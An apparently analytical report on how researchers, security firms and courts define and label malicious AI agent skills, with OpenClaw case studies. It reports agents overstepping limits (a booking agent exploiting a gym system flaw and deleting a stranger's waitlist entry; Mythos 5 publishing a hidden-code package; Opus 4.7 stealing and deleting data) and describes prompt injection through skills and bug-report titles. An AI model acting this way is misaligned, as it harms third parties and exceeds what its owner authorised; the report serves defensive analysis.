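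An employee of an Australian AI company, called Andrew in the press, asked OpenClaw, running Claude, to book a place in a popular morning gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed, according to *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026), which cites a report by the broadcaster ABC. The agent then removed another person from a waitlist without being asked.

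Sharma calls this Australia's first known autonomous cyberattack, though the harm was a lost place in a gym class. The agent used a security flaw without permission and deleted a stranger's entry in a database, and its owner would have had no reason to expect either. In September Anthropic wrote that the misbehaviour in its cybersecurity tests was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. The gym case suggests that an everyday request can lead to milder forms of misbehaviour, though Anthropic's statement may hold for anything as serious as the PyPI package.

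### What a victim would notice

These cases lack several things that an infostealer has. No operator was waiting to use or sell the data. A token that a careless skill prints may never reach anybody, and Mythos 5 took credentials but used them only to pursue its exercise. The developers of the careless skills didn't plan the leaks, and Anthropic found no attempt to cover up the break-ins.

A victim would see very little of this at the time. Anthropic had reached two of the three companies affected by the incidents it disclosed in July, and neither had detected the intrusion. If the company that Opus 4.7 attacked had checked its records, it would have found stolen credentials, copied customer data and deleted rows, as a criminal might have left. The person who lost a place on the gym's waitlist could have suspected a rival, a software bug or the gym.

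Accidental harm differs from a malicious attack mostly in what happens afterwards. Anthropic contacted, or tried to contact, the organisations its models had harmed, and it had a transcript of each step the models took. An honest skill author can answer a bug report and publish a fix. Victims of an infostealer usually get no such help from its operator and have to work out for themselves what was taken.

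Intent therefore matters much for blame and for naming. It would be false to call the developers of 437 careless skills malware publishers, and doing so might make other developers less willing to admit a leak. But a lack of malice doesn't clear everyone of responsibility. Anthropic and its testing partner failed to check whether a network was isolated before running models on it with instructions to attack, and Anthropic accepted that either of them could have caught the problem sooner. It is fair to call both that failure and the skills negligent. Researchers and security companies separately dispute whether a definition of malicious skills should require intent.

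Whatever the intent, a defender first has to revoke the exposed credential, find out who used it and remove the component that leaked it. PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's package automatically, without first establishing who had written it or why. That was right, because the package was built to run hidden code on other people's machines, and it did. A company that looked only for malicious skills would have missed 437 of the 520 leaking skills in Chen and colleagues' sample.

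Intent can still help a defender predict what will happen next. One filter may be enough to stop a careless script, which doesn't adapt when blocked, but a thief will look for another way in. An agent trying to finish its task can do the same, even though nobody intends harm. A notice or a paywall may not stop it, which is a reason to enforce limits on its files, accounts and network access outside the model.

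## How researchers and security companies define and name malicious skills

ClawHub approves skills rated harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. These ratings depend on a definition of "malicious", which researchers and security companies haven't agreed on. Their definitions draw on five tests: what the author intended, whether the user gave informed consent, whether the skill's behaviour matches its description, whether it stays within its authority, and whether it does harm. Each test misclassifies some skills, so most definitions combine several.

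### Five tests and where they fail

The textbook *Computer Security and the Internet* points out that whether a program counts as malware depends on context as well as on what the program can do. It mentions the SSH server, ordinary software for logging in to a machine remotely. An administrator installs one to do maintenance, but an intruder can install the same program as a backdoor.

Intent is the test closest to the ordinary meaning of "malicious", and it is often easier to infer than it sounds. For example, one actor in Liu and colleagues' collection could not have accidentally published 85 skills that impersonate well-known brands and fetch code from an outside server.

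A single skill is harder to judge when its first steps look innocent. The antivirus company ESET describes a group of "debugging helper" skills that tried to open remote command lines within the local network. A developer might do this when testing in a lab, whereas an attacker would normally connect to a server outside the network. But the skills also downloaded scripts that led to the theft of login keys and the installation of a coin miner, a program that uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency. A reviewer who judged intent by the first step alone would have approved them.

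Consent explains why a password manager is not an infostealer. Both collect passwords and may send them to a server, but the owner of the passwords asked the manager to do it. It is harder to decide when consent is informed. In most of the malicious skills that VirusTotal has analysed, the harmful instruction is visible to anyone who reads the files, so these skills would pass if publishing an instruction counted as giving notice. Clicking "approve" isn't good evidence of understanding either, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment let through most of the plainly dangerous commands they saw. A user also can't consent to harm on behalf of other people. The person whom the gym-booking agent removed from the waitlist had not agreed to it, even if the agent's owner had agreed to everything it did.

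Comparing what a skill does with its description avoids guessing what anyone intended. As before, let D be the set of actions a skill declares, and let B be the set of actions it causes. The undisclosed behaviour is B \ D, and a skill fails the test if this set isn't empty. The weather tool on ClawHub declared only that it fetched forecasts, but it also sent away the user's keys, so that action was in B \ D.

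Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* automates the comparison between a skill's declared and actual behaviour, covering its metadata, code and written instructions. Across a whole registry, most skills deviated from their declared behaviour, which is too many for deviation alone to define malice. An honest author may not think to mention a temporary file or a check for updates in a short description. The test needs a further rule about which omissions matter, and undeclared use of credentials would be an obvious candidate. The test also passes any skill that is open about doing harm, such as one that offers to copy the messages from a former partner's phone.

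The person who consents to an action usually has the authority to allow it, but not always. An employee may knowingly let a skill upload customer records when only the employer can authorise the upload. The test of authority also applies when there is no skill to examine. For example, nobody had authorised Mythos 5 to publish a package on PyPI, regardless of what the model inferred about its environment.

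The test fails when a reviewer assumes the user authorised everything the agent's permissions allow. The email skill that copied messages to an outsider stayed within the agent's permissions, but the user hadn't authorised that recipient. Checking what the permission was for would be a better test, but most configurations record only which tools an agent may use.

The remaining criterion is harm, which matters most to the victim. In *A General Definition of Malware*, Kramer and Bradfield (2010) argue that harm should replace intent, because outsiders can observe effects but generally can't observe intentions. But a test of actual harm doesn't distinguish a careless author from a thief, and it misses attacks that fail. The weather tool, for example, does no harm on a computer that lacks the file it looks for. Counting likely harm as well would catch the tool, but reviewers would then have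 to predict what a skill will do on other people's computers.

### Liu and colleagues' six categories

Liu and colleagues had to write their own definition because neither of the registries they studied vetted skills. They call a skill malicious if it shows at least one of six kinds of behaviour and its implementation suggests intentional abuse rather than an incidental bug. Most of these kinds of behaviour also occur in some legitimate software.

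| Category | What it covers | Legitimate software that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | Collecting keys, tokens or passwords without authorisation | None, if it is clear what the user authorised |
| Data exfiltration | Sending sensitive data to an outside server | A backup tool |
| Remote execution | Downloading and running outside code | An installer |
| Privilege abuse | Gaining more permissions than the stated function needs | A tool with out-of-date documentation |
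| Agent manipulation | Adding instructions that bypass safety controls | A test of an agent's defences |
| Hidden functionality | Abilities that nobody could infer from the description | A tool that reports usage statistics without mentioning it |

Without the requirement of intent, the definition would cover a backup tool that uploads a private file. The requirement also excludes negligence, so a skill that prints its user's login tokens because of a forgotten debugging line is not malicious, however many tokens leak.

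This suits a study of attackers' methods, where including honest mistakes would confuse the results. It suits a registry less well, because a registry must also decide what to do about the debugging line. Judgements of intent are also hard to reproduce, as Yang and colleagues' disagreement over the same skills showed.

### Microsoft's criteria

Microsoft publishes the criteria its security products use to classify software, which include more categories than just malicious and benign. Microsoft wrote the criteria for Windows programs and doesn't mention skills, but they apply fairly well to them.

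Microsoft defines malware as "an application or code that compromises user security" and says it generally aims to trick, cheat or defraud. It separates malware from unwanted software and potentially unwanted applications (PUAs). Unwanted software doesn't keep users in control of their device. It may give no clear notice of what it does, install other programs without permission, redirect web traffic or resist removal. PUAs include advertising software and programs that offer to install unrelated ones. Another category, vulnerable software, has security flaws, which may be unintentional.

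Applied to skills, the criteria might sort some familiar cases like this:

- A skill with a false prerequisite that installs an infostealer is malware, specifically a trojan.
- A skill that does its job but sends the user's activity to its author without asking is unwanted software, because Microsoft requires notice and consent for this.
- A skill that leaves instructions in a memory file after the user deletes it could also be unwanted software, since users must be able to revoke what they authorised.
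- A skill that offers an unrelated developer's program, which it doesn't need, is a PUA.
- A skill with a forgotten debugging line is vulnerable software.

Microsoft also has a status for software it doesn't yet know enough about. Windows may warn about such a program, but the user can still run it. The same treatment would be a sensible default for new skills, since most will be unfamiliar but harmless.

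Microsoft lists "hacktools" as malware and defines them as tools that someone can use to gain unauthorised access to a device, without mentioning what the author or user intends. Liu and colleagues' reviewers cleared programs for testing a company's defences, so Microsoft could class a skill as malware that these reviewers would consider legitimate.

A program can also be classed as a potentially unwanted application (PUA) for "poor industry reputation", which means that other trusted security companies detect it. Sharing verdicts helps companies react faster, but it can also spread one company's mistake to the others.

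### A formal definition

Kramer and Bradfield define malware in a single sentence of modal logic. Their starting point is that software does harm by making another system stop behaving as intended. Write correct(t) if system t behaves as intended, and s(t) for system t after s has acted on it. Then s damages t if

correct(t) and not correct(s(t)).

Damage may also be indirect, passing through other systems on the way. It isn't enough to call everything that does damage malware, because an antivirus program damages the malware it disables. Kramer and Bradfield therefore define malware as

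mal(s) if and only if s ⊨ νM(∃D(∀D(M))).

Here ⊨ means that s satisfies the formula, and M is the set of malware. ∀D(M) describes a system that damages only malware or damages nothing. ∃D means that s damages at least one such system. In words, malware is software that damages a system that is either harmless or damages only malware.

The definition is circular, since "malware" appears on both sides. The symbol ν resolves this by choosing the largest set that fits. Kramer and Bradfield explain the procedure as assuming that everything is malware and then removing what is clearly safe, in rounds:

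1. Remove every system that damages nothing, such as a calculator.
2. Remove every system that damages only attackers of the systems already removed. An infostealer that attacks harmless programs stays on the list, but an antivirus program that disables only infostealers comes off it.
3. Repeat the second step for systems that damage only the attackers of antivirus programs, and so on.

For a skill, t is the agent and s(t) is the agent with the skill installed. If the agent kept its owner's keys private before installation and sends them to someone else afterwards, the skill has damaged it. This definition applies whether the skill used a script or a plain-language instruction, which is an advantage over definitions that refer to programs or code.

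Kramer and Bradfield classify everything as either malware or "benware", so a skill whose debugging line makes a previously correct agent leak tokens is malware under their definition. They accept this consequence and call malice "immaterial".

A larger problem is how to determine correct(t). Kramer and Bradfield give the example of a sorting program, which is correct if its output is in order. But an agent may have only a request to tidy up an inbox, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that includes deleting old newsletters. The definition therefore depends on the user's intention instead of the program author's, and users rarely write down their intentions in full.

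Kramer and Bradfield also show that a computer can decide whether a system is malware if it can decide which systems damage or repair which others. This is hard to decide for agents, because the same skill may mislead one model and have no effect on another. The definition is most useful for showing that harm depends on what a system was supposed to do. A registry would find Microsoft's categories easier to apply.

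### Trojan families and skill types

Security companies also name the malware they find, and the name includes part of the definition. Microsoft follows a naming scheme from the Computer Antivirus Research Organization, in which one part of the name, the type, describes what the malware does on the computer. Other parts of such names typically give the platform and the family, which is a group of related samples.

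Antiy CERT put the ClawHavoc skills into a new family, Trojan/OpenClaw.PolySkill. This was the first time Antiy had used OpenClaw as an environment in its naming database, where Windows or macOS would normally appear. "Poly" refers to a skill's mix of code, data, configuration and metadata, and to its ability to both manipulate OpenClaw and deceive the user.

The family includes skills that lure people into downloading malware, open a remote connection for an attacker or steal information. In its sample tables, Antiy gives the same name to an instruction file, a Python script and a JavaScript file. It acknowledges that some samples are phishing text with links rather than traditional malicious code. Programs downloaded through these skills keep their existing names, so Antiy still calls Atomic Stealer Trojan/MacOS.Amos.

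A single name makes it easy to block a whole campaign but gives victims little guidance, since one PolySkill sample may have stolen a few keys and another may have let an intruder onto the machine. The name is also poor evidence of a common author, because Antiy grouped the samples by their form, across 12 accounts, and wrote that the relationships among the people behind them needed further analysis.

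VirusTotal instead names skills by what they do. In February, it adapted older terms, using "semantic worm" for a skill that spreads from agent to agent and "cognitive rootkit" for one that changes how an agent behaves the next time it starts. By October its labels had become more regular, as the samples in *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) show. A typical label is Stealer:OpenClaw/Skilldrop14c1b950!sem.

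The first word is the type and the second the platform, which is either OpenClaw or "Agentic", apparently for skills not tied to one agent. The family name ends in eight characters, usually the start of the sample's own digital fingerprint. The suffix is probably short for "semantic". The samples include four types:

| Type | Example from VirusTotal's samples |
|---|---|
| Stealer | An email skill that sends an outsider a hidden copy of every message |
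| Loader | A code-review checklist that has the agent download and run a script |
| Backdoor | A blockchain query tool that registers the agent with an outside hub |
| Hijacker | A health-statistics skill that makes the agent report a false malaria figure |

Types such as "stealer" and "hijacker" are more useful to a victim than "trojan". The owner should replace credentials after an attack by a stealer, while after a hijacking the main task may be finding out which of the agent's answers were false. The false malaria figure would be hard to classify under most older schemes, because nobody has stolen anything or gained access to the computer.

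A skill's type doesn't show that its author meant harm, though. VirusTotal labelled one template a "stealer" although it contained only a placeholder where the harmful command would go. It labelled another skill a hijacker although its hidden instruction only opened the computer's calculator, which researchers customarily do to demonstrate an attack without causing damage. VirusTotal's reason is that both were circulating as installable skills and the method would work the same way with a harmful instruction. That is a fair reason to flag them, but a reader who sees "stealer" will probably assume that somebody tried to steal something.

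### VirusTotal's October analysis

According to the same October post, VirusTotal analysed 35,878 skills and classed 6,637 (18.5%) as malicious. People had submitted these skills to a malware-scanning service, so the percentage doesn't apply to skills in general.

About 4,100 of the skills that VirusTotal considers malicious, or 62%, contained no malicious code. The harmful part was an instruction in ordinary language in the skill's documentation. Such a skill can still lead to a conventional infection through a false prerequisite, but a definition that requires harmful code inside the skill would miss it.

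Only 90 of the 6,637 skills (1.4%) hid the instruction from a reviewer viewing the file in a browser or editor while leaving it readable to the agent. VirusTotal calls this a lower bound because it counted a skill only if the hidden text was the same text its system had flagged as malicious. Even if the true number were several times higher, this kind of concealment would be rare.

Definitions of malware that rely on covertness are hard to apply to malicious skills. The essay *What is Malware?* recommends, as a reasonable starting point, the NIST definition, which requires a program to be inserted covertly. If "covertly" means hidden from a person who reads the files, this definition excludes up to 98.6% of VirusTotal's malicious skills, whether or not they count as programs. A looser reading would include instructions that are visible but look routine. This fits the cases better, but it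 depends on what an ordinary reader would notice.

VirusTotal also looked at skills that tell the agent to keep quiet about what it does or to write to its memory files. It gave no count for these because legitimate skills use similar phrases, and simple rules couldn't reliably tell the two apart. For example, a legitimate skill may run a routine check "silently" to spare the user a page of output. A reviewer therefore has to look at what the agent is keeping quiet about.

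### What the label applies to

People sometimes disagree about a verdict because they are judging different things. They may be labeling the agent program, a component such as a skill, the configuration, or the whole combination installed on one machine. This choice changes the verdict in three cases from earlier sections.

| What is judged | Weather tool on ClawHub | AGENTS.md file planted in Downloads | Google Workspace skill that prints tokens |
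|---|---|---|---|
| Agent program | Not malicious | Not malicious | Not malicious |
| Component | Malicious | No skill or plugin involved | Negligent |
| Configuration | Not malicious, though it may leave keys readable | Malicious | Not malicious |
| Installed combination | Compromised if the tool finds the keys and can send them | Compromised once the agent follows the file | Exposed, and compromised if someone obtains the tokens |

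In the first column, OpenClaw did what its developers designed it to do, and one component used it to steal, so neither "malware" nor "safe" describes OpenClaw well. The middle column gives the clearest reason to treat a configuration as potentially malicious in itself. Google Cloud notes that the instruction files coding agents read can influence which tools an agent uses and which files it trusts, and that these files can matter for security even if they contain no exploit code.

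Even "component" can be ambiguous. The software-security company Socket points out that a skill can pass basic file checks although the program it leads to does not. The checks are then right about the skill's files, but the skill is still unsafe to install. ESET makes a similar point about the debugging helpers it describes, where malicious intent can become apparent two or more stages after installation. A verdict on a skill should therefore cover whatever the skill predictably causes the agent to fetch.

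It should also specify a version, since a skill can turn harmful without changing its name, as the copied Paperclip skills did. The fingerprint in VirusTotal's labels ties the verdict to particular content instead of a name that anyone can reuse.

Kramer and Bradfield avoid part of this problem by defining malware over software systems, not separate pieces of software. Their test judges a skill by comparing the agent before and after the skill acts on it, so the result may differ from one installation to the next. A registry can't test every user's set-up, so it has to judge the skill against a typical one. After an incident, an investigator has to start with the agent and skill together, because a malicious skill may have failed, and a serious leak may have been caused by a skill that was only careless.

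### When a publisher sues over a label

Publishers can lose users when their software gets an unfavorable label, and some have sued. The leading US cases concern ordinary software and depend partly on section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act. Part of that section protects companies that give users the technical means to block material that the company or the user considers objectionable.

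Zango distributed software that gave people free videos and games in return for viewing ads. It sued the antivirus company Kaspersky for blocking its programs. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that section 230 protected Kaspersky. One judge agreed with the result but warned that a company might abuse such broad protection to block competitors.

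Enigma and Malwarebytes both sell security software. In 2016 Malwarebytes began to flag two of Enigma's products as potentially unwanted programs, and Enigma alleged that it did so to drive customers away from a rival. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit held in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* that section 230 doesn't protect a company that blocks a competitor's software for anticompetitive reasons. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year.

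The trial court then dismissed the suit again because it considered the labels opinions. In June 2023 the Ninth Circuit reversed much of that decision, with one judge dissenting. It held that a security company makes a factual claim when it calls a competitor's software "malicious" and a "threat", and that such a claim can support a suit for false advertising. Whether a program is "potentially unwanted" is largely a matter of opinion, since it depends on what a user wants. The court let the case continue without deciding whether Malwarebytes's labels were false.

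The courts have therefore left security companies a good deal of freedom, but less when they label a competitor. That could matter for skills, because some companies that publish verdicts on them, such as AIR, also have skills of their own to promote. Labels such as "stealer" and "backdoor" look like factual claims, since an expert can check whether a skill sends keys to an outsider. A company that uses these labels would be wise to keep the exact version it examined and a record of what it did.

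## Applying the definitions to borderline cases

The ClawHub weather tool that sent away its users' keys is malicious on all five tests: intent, consent, description, authority and harm. The tests are less consistent when a component does something unwelcome but not plainly theft, or when its author may have had a respectable reason. Sophos concedes that the security industry has no agreed test for malware and mostly relies on "I know it when I see it".

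### A legitimate agent installed without consent

Cline is an open-source coding agent available from the npm registry. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release a new version of its command-line program. Cline's *Post-mortem* reports that the release differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added step that installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. Cline's developers replaced it about eight hours later. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the release was downloaded roughly 4,000 times and that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

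The attacker also got in through an agent. Cline's developers had been using Claude to sort bug reports, which anyone with a GitHub account could submit, and had given it permission to run commands. The researcher Adnan Khan found that an instruction planted in a report's title could eventually expose Cline's publishing credentials, and reported this on 1 January. The developers acted only after Khan published the finding on 9 February, and they deleted the wrong token, so the exposed one still worked eight days later.

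In its account, Cline calls the payload benign, says that no malicious code reached anyone, and adds that OpenClaw "does not pose a security risk". But OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists the same release as "Malicious code in cline", although it also describes OpenClaw as legitimate. Microsoft's criteria suggest that the release is instead "unwanted software", because it installed other software without permission. It doesn't fit Microsoft's definition of a downloader, which is a type of malware that fetches other malware, because OpenClaw isn't malware.

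Cline and OSV disagree partly because Cline is judging OpenClaw itself and OSV is judging the release that delivered it. Cline is right that OpenClaw is a legitimate project but wrong that no malicious code reached anyone, because an intruder wrote the added step to run on other people's machines. Cline's remark about security risk also goes too far. Two days after the attack, Microsoft told companies to treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials".

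The release clearly fails the tests of consent, description and authority, but harm is harder to show. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs rated the impact as low because the installation did not start OpenClaw's gateway, so the agent stayed idle. Nobody knows who the attacker was or what they wanted. If the release had also started the gateway and let an outsider connect, it would have been a backdoor built from legitimate software. It would have been an ordinary dependency if Cline's own developers had announced that Cline now needed OpenClaw.

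### Skills that make money for their publisher

Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, after the registry had begun scanning skills, and found five harmful ones still available. Three are easy to classify. Two of these posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for traders, and led to an infostealer for Macs. The third delivered Atomic Stealer and was still available for download in mid-May, although the security company JFrog had disclosed it in March.

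The other two stole no credentials. One, money-radar, advised people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore on brokers, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and money transfers. Before answering any question, it fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's server. Each product had a referral link that could earn the publisher a commission, and the skill's instructions required the agent to always use these links. The publisher could change the list at any time.

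Unit 42 considers this a new kind of threat because the referral link arrives inside what looks like expert advice. Guo and colleagues might agree, since their list of malicious behaviours includes putting biased content into an agent's answers. But many comparison websites also earn money from referral links, and anyone who read SKILL.md could have known about the commission because the instruction was in plain view. Someone who just asked the agent for a good broker probably wouldn't have known.

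Microsoft's rules for advertisements are a reasonable standard here. An advertisement must not mislead, and users must be able to tell it from the content around it. A paid recommendation that the agent presents as neutral advice fails this standard, so "potentially unwanted application" seems the best label. Unit 42 doesn't report that anyone lost money or received worse advice. Evidence that the publisher chose products for their commissions, against users' interests, would justify a harsher label.

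Money-radar's server was a separate reason to block it. Unit 42 had seen the server's domain in earlier attacks that tricked people into pasting harmful commands, and the server could have sent something worse than referral links.

The last of the five, letssendit, recruited agents for the launch of a meme token, a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly to speculate. The agents paid money into the operator's wallet. The operator then bought tokens at the lowest price before allocating any to the agents. Next, the operator opened trading to the public, who could mistake the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 calls this front-running and a pump-and-dump scheme, in which the operator sells after the scheme has inflated the price.

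Even if every agent's owner had read and accepted these terms, the outside buyers had not. The skill is therefore malicious if it worked as Unit 42 describes. However, Unit 42 doesn't say how many agents were involved or how much was lost, and it describes part of the fraud as something the scheme could do. If everyone had been clearly told that the operator had bought first, the scheme would have been more like an ordinary bad investment.

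OpenClaw's team deleted all five skills and banned their publishers.

### Skills that enrol, recruit or rewrite the agent

The possible art project that made agents contact a website every four hours also instructed them to spread the skill to others and recorded who had referred whom, according to VirusTotal. VirusTotal says it was presented as a "collective consciousness" for agents and compares it to multi-level marketing.

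The skill's functions resemble those of two kinds of malware on Microsoft's list. Command-and-control malware takes instructions from a hacker's server, and a worm spreads to other devices, sometimes through messaging or social networks. But the skill was fairly open about what it did, and VirusTotal didn't find that the skill's author had used the network for anything harmful.

An owner who read the file and installed the skill may have wanted to take part, but the owners of the recruited agents hadn't agreed to anything. Whether the skill behaves like malware depends mostly on whether an agent approached by another asks its owner before joining. If it asks, the approach is just an invitation. If it joins by itself, the skill is spreading much as a worm does, even if the website is harmless.

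Existing lists of malicious behaviour don't cover recruitment well. Guo and colleagues define 15 kinds, none of them specifically about recruitment. Six are aimed at the agent's reasoning, such as replacing its identity or redirecting its task. They checked the list against real samples and concluded that it omitted no widespread behaviour. That may be true, since only a few of their samples from public sites attacked the agent itself, and those targeted its identity, how its sessions start and end, or the priority order of its instructions.

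Rewriting an agent's identity isn't by itself a sign of malice. OpenClaw keeps the agent's personality in a text file that the owner can edit, and some people will install a skill to change it. It matters more whether the new text changes whom the agent obeys.

The skill that called itself the first AI religion and a "benign memetic virus" fits Microsoft's description of unwanted software because its reminders could remain after it was removed. The skill would have been malicious if those reminders had told the agent to stop asking for approval or to favour an outsider's websites.

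### Demonstrations published as working skills

If researchers publish a demonstration of an attack as an installable skill, people who know nothing about the research may run it.

VirusTotal found a skill called evilweather that showed a real forecast while trying to give its author a permanent login to the machine. VirusTotal called it both a proof of concept and "a direct backdoor attempt". The name suggests a demonstration, since a thief would probably choose something less obvious, but the skill is a working backdoor whatever its author planned, because the author could return at any time to any machine where the attempt succeeded. It would fail on many of the minimal containers in which people run agents.

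The two samples from VirusTotal's October analysis that contained a placeholder command and opened a calculator gave their authors nothing, so "demonstration" would describe them better than "stealer" or "hijacker". A registry could still remove them.

For any such skill, a reviewer needs to know whether the payload can do damage, whether it sends anything to the author, and whether the skill's page explains this before installation. A researcher's explanation after the skill has run on strangers' machines is useful evidence of intent, but the owners of those machines needed it beforehand to give consent.

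### Password managers and security-testing tools

A skill for a password manager has to read passwords, and a security-testing tool has to try to break into systems. Sophos notes that OpenClaw has a skill for the password manager 1Password, and warns that a stranger might obtain passwords just by emailing the agent to ask for them. The danger comes from connecting the same agent to a password store and a public mailbox. The skill itself passes all five tests as long as it reads only the passwords its owner asks for and sends them only where the owner intends, but it would fail if it sent them to even one undeclared recipient.

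For a security-testing tool, the most important permission is the target owner's. A company can authorise an employee to attack its own servers, but the same employee using the same version of the tool on a competitor's servers would be breaking in. The skill's files are identical in both cases, so a registry can judge only whether the tool's description is accurate. Microsoft's "hacktool" category doesn't take the owner's permission into account.

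Honest authors often have to contest warnings about their skills. OpenClaw reported in spring 2026 that ClawHub's team had closed more than 700 moderation issues in a month. About 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the automated system had wrongly flagged as suspicious. OpenClaw didn't say how many flags were correct, so the error rate can't be calculated from these figures. It also didn't say how many of the skills were security tools.

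Security software has raised similar alarms about whole agents. In *False Positive*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that SentinelOne blocked Google's Antigravity coding agent as ransomware. The user suspects that Antigravity's automated commands and rapid file creation caused the alarm. In *Windows Defender flags Codex computer-use helper as Trojan:Win32/ClickFix.DE!MTB*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports this detection on two computers. The helper program had no digital signature, and another participant advised keeping it blocked until Microsoft or OpenAI could confirm the file was genuine. This advice was sensible because users can't easily check an unsigned file themselves.

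### How companies and governments treat OpenClaw itself

At least one security company, Sophos, detects the unmodified OpenClaw program, which it classes as a potentially unwanted application. Sophos says the agent combines private data, untrusted messages and a way to send information out, and that even experienced companies would struggle to make it safe while keeping it useful. It doesn't accuse the developers of deceiving anyone. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* describes tools that find OpenClaw on a company's systems and can respond automatically. A company can use these tools without deciding whether the program is unwanted.

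OpenClaw doesn't obviously fit Microsoft's detailed criteria for potentially unwanted applications, most of which concern things like advertising, bundled programs and cryptocurrency mining. The exception is "poor industry reputation", and Sophos's detection of OpenClaw could help Microsoft justify its own under that criterion. A Microsoft help page for the general public is looser, and describes a grey area that includes apps "that we don't have a lot of confidence in".

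The widest official restrictions were in China. *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Star, says government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices in March warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some employees were not allowed to install it even on personal phones that used the company's network, while other notices only required prior approval. One Reuters source worked at an agency that had advised against OpenClaw without banning it.

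China's national computer emergency centre gave the technical grounds in an alert reported by TechNode (2026). It warned that OpenClaw had weak default security settings and could leak credentials, accidentally delete data or load malicious plugins if users gave it excessive privileges. But China did not treat OpenClaw simply as malware. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines in the same period. Several local governments were subsidising companies that built on OpenClaw, and one Shenzhen district had used it to make an agent for civil servants.

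Other authorities were milder:

- Germany's Federal Office for Information Security thinks only IT experts should use it, according to osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines, Urges IT Experts Only to Use OpenClaw*.
- The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium handled a serious flaw in OpenClaw as it would a flaw in other software, by urging users to install the update.
- Hong Kong already required government departments to assess the risks before installing any software, as The Standard noted in its report on the mainland's restrictions.

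Private companies also banned it. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) names Meta, and the OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026) names Naver, Kakao and Danggeun. Both are AI-generated summaries of news reports. A ban shows that an employer considers the program too risky for its own computers, which is a much weaker claim than calling it malicious.

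### The argument over OpenClaw's defaults

Microsoft and Sophos both object that OpenClaw exposes its owner's credentials and data to untrusted text, and the default settings strengthen their case. OpenClaw's documentation states that these settings let the agent run commands on its host machine without asking for approval, and calls this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself."

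Steinberger replies that critics often report the product's purpose as a defect. OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026, and its maintainers closed 746 of them (57%) as invalid. Of the 109 that claimed a critical flaw, they closed 95. Many complained that the agent could run commands, which it was built to do. Steinberger also argues that the design assumes a single trusted operator, though he accepts that nothing with these abilities is safe by default.

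He also objects to *Agents of Chaos*, a paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. The researchers had turned off guardrails, given the agents administrator rights and left out the sandbox. He complains that the paper presents the results as what ordinary users get.

The point about administrator rights is fair. But his complaint that the researchers also allowed broad access to commands is less convincing, because OpenClaw lets the agent run commands without approval by default. The maintainers judged the reports against their own statement of what OpenClaw should do. That is a reasonable way to sort bugs, but it can't show whether the design suits a bank. They did publish 535 of the reports, almost five a day.

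None of this makes OpenClaw malware. Its owner chooses to install it, and there is no sign that its developers built it to work against the owner. It also passes the description test, though that doesn't mean much because its description is so broad. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) quotes its creators' definition, "the AI that actually does things". Whether a person has the authority to install it depends on the computer. Someone can install OpenClaw on their own laptop, but an employee of a Chinese state bank who installs it on an office machine may be breaking the bank's rules.

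### A rule and its hardest case

In the table, "fails" means that the result counts towards calling the component malicious.

| Case | Intent | Consent | Description | Authority | Harm | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered Cline release | Deliberate, aim unknown | Fails | Fails | Fails | Little found | Malicious |
| money-radar | Commission | Fails if the agent doesn't mention the commission | Partly fails | Passes | None shown | Potentially unwanted |
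| letssendit | Fails | Fails for outside buyers | Unclear | Passes only for owners who agreed | Likely | Malicious |
| Recruiting skill | Unclear | Fails if other agents join without asking | Mostly passes | Fails in the same case | None shown | Unwanted |
| evilweather | Fails, unless it was only a demonstration | Fails | Fails | Fails | Depends on the machine | Malicious |
| Harmless demonstration, clearly labelled | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Demonstration |
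| Password manager | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Legitimate |
| Security-testing tool | Passes | Passes if the target's owner agrees | Passes | Passes if the target's owner agrees | Depends on the target | Legitimate, easy to misuse |
| OpenClaw, installed by its owner | Passes | Passes | Passes, but the description is very broad | Depends on who owns the computer | Depends on the configuration | Legitimate, high risk |

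Consent comes closest to separating malicious components from the rest, if it is required from everyone the component affects and not just the person who installed it. But a lack of consent doesn't by itself make a component malicious. Users of a careless skill haven't agreed to a leak, and nobody would call a skill malicious for failing to mention that it checks for updates. The cases support a rule that also considers the author's purpose and what is at stake: a component is malicious if its author made it to take credentials, data, money, or control of a machine or agent from someone who hasn't knowingly agreed.

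A careless skill isn't malicious under this rule, because its author didn't make it to take anything. The password manager isn't malicious either, because its user has agreed to what it does. money-radar is unwanted rather than malicious unless someone shows that it cost its users money. The verdict on the recruiting skill would change if it took over other people's agents without permission.

The Cline release is the hardest case because nobody has shown a loss, the attacker's aim is unknown and the installed program is legitimate. The release is still malicious under the rule because the attacker deliberately took control of strangers' machines for long enough to install a program.

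The Cline attack differs from a publisher adding unrelated programs to its own installer, which Microsoft calls unwanted software, not malware. Such a publisher abuses the trust of its users. Cline's users had trusted its developers to run code on their machines, and the attacker used a stolen token to pose as someone they trusted.

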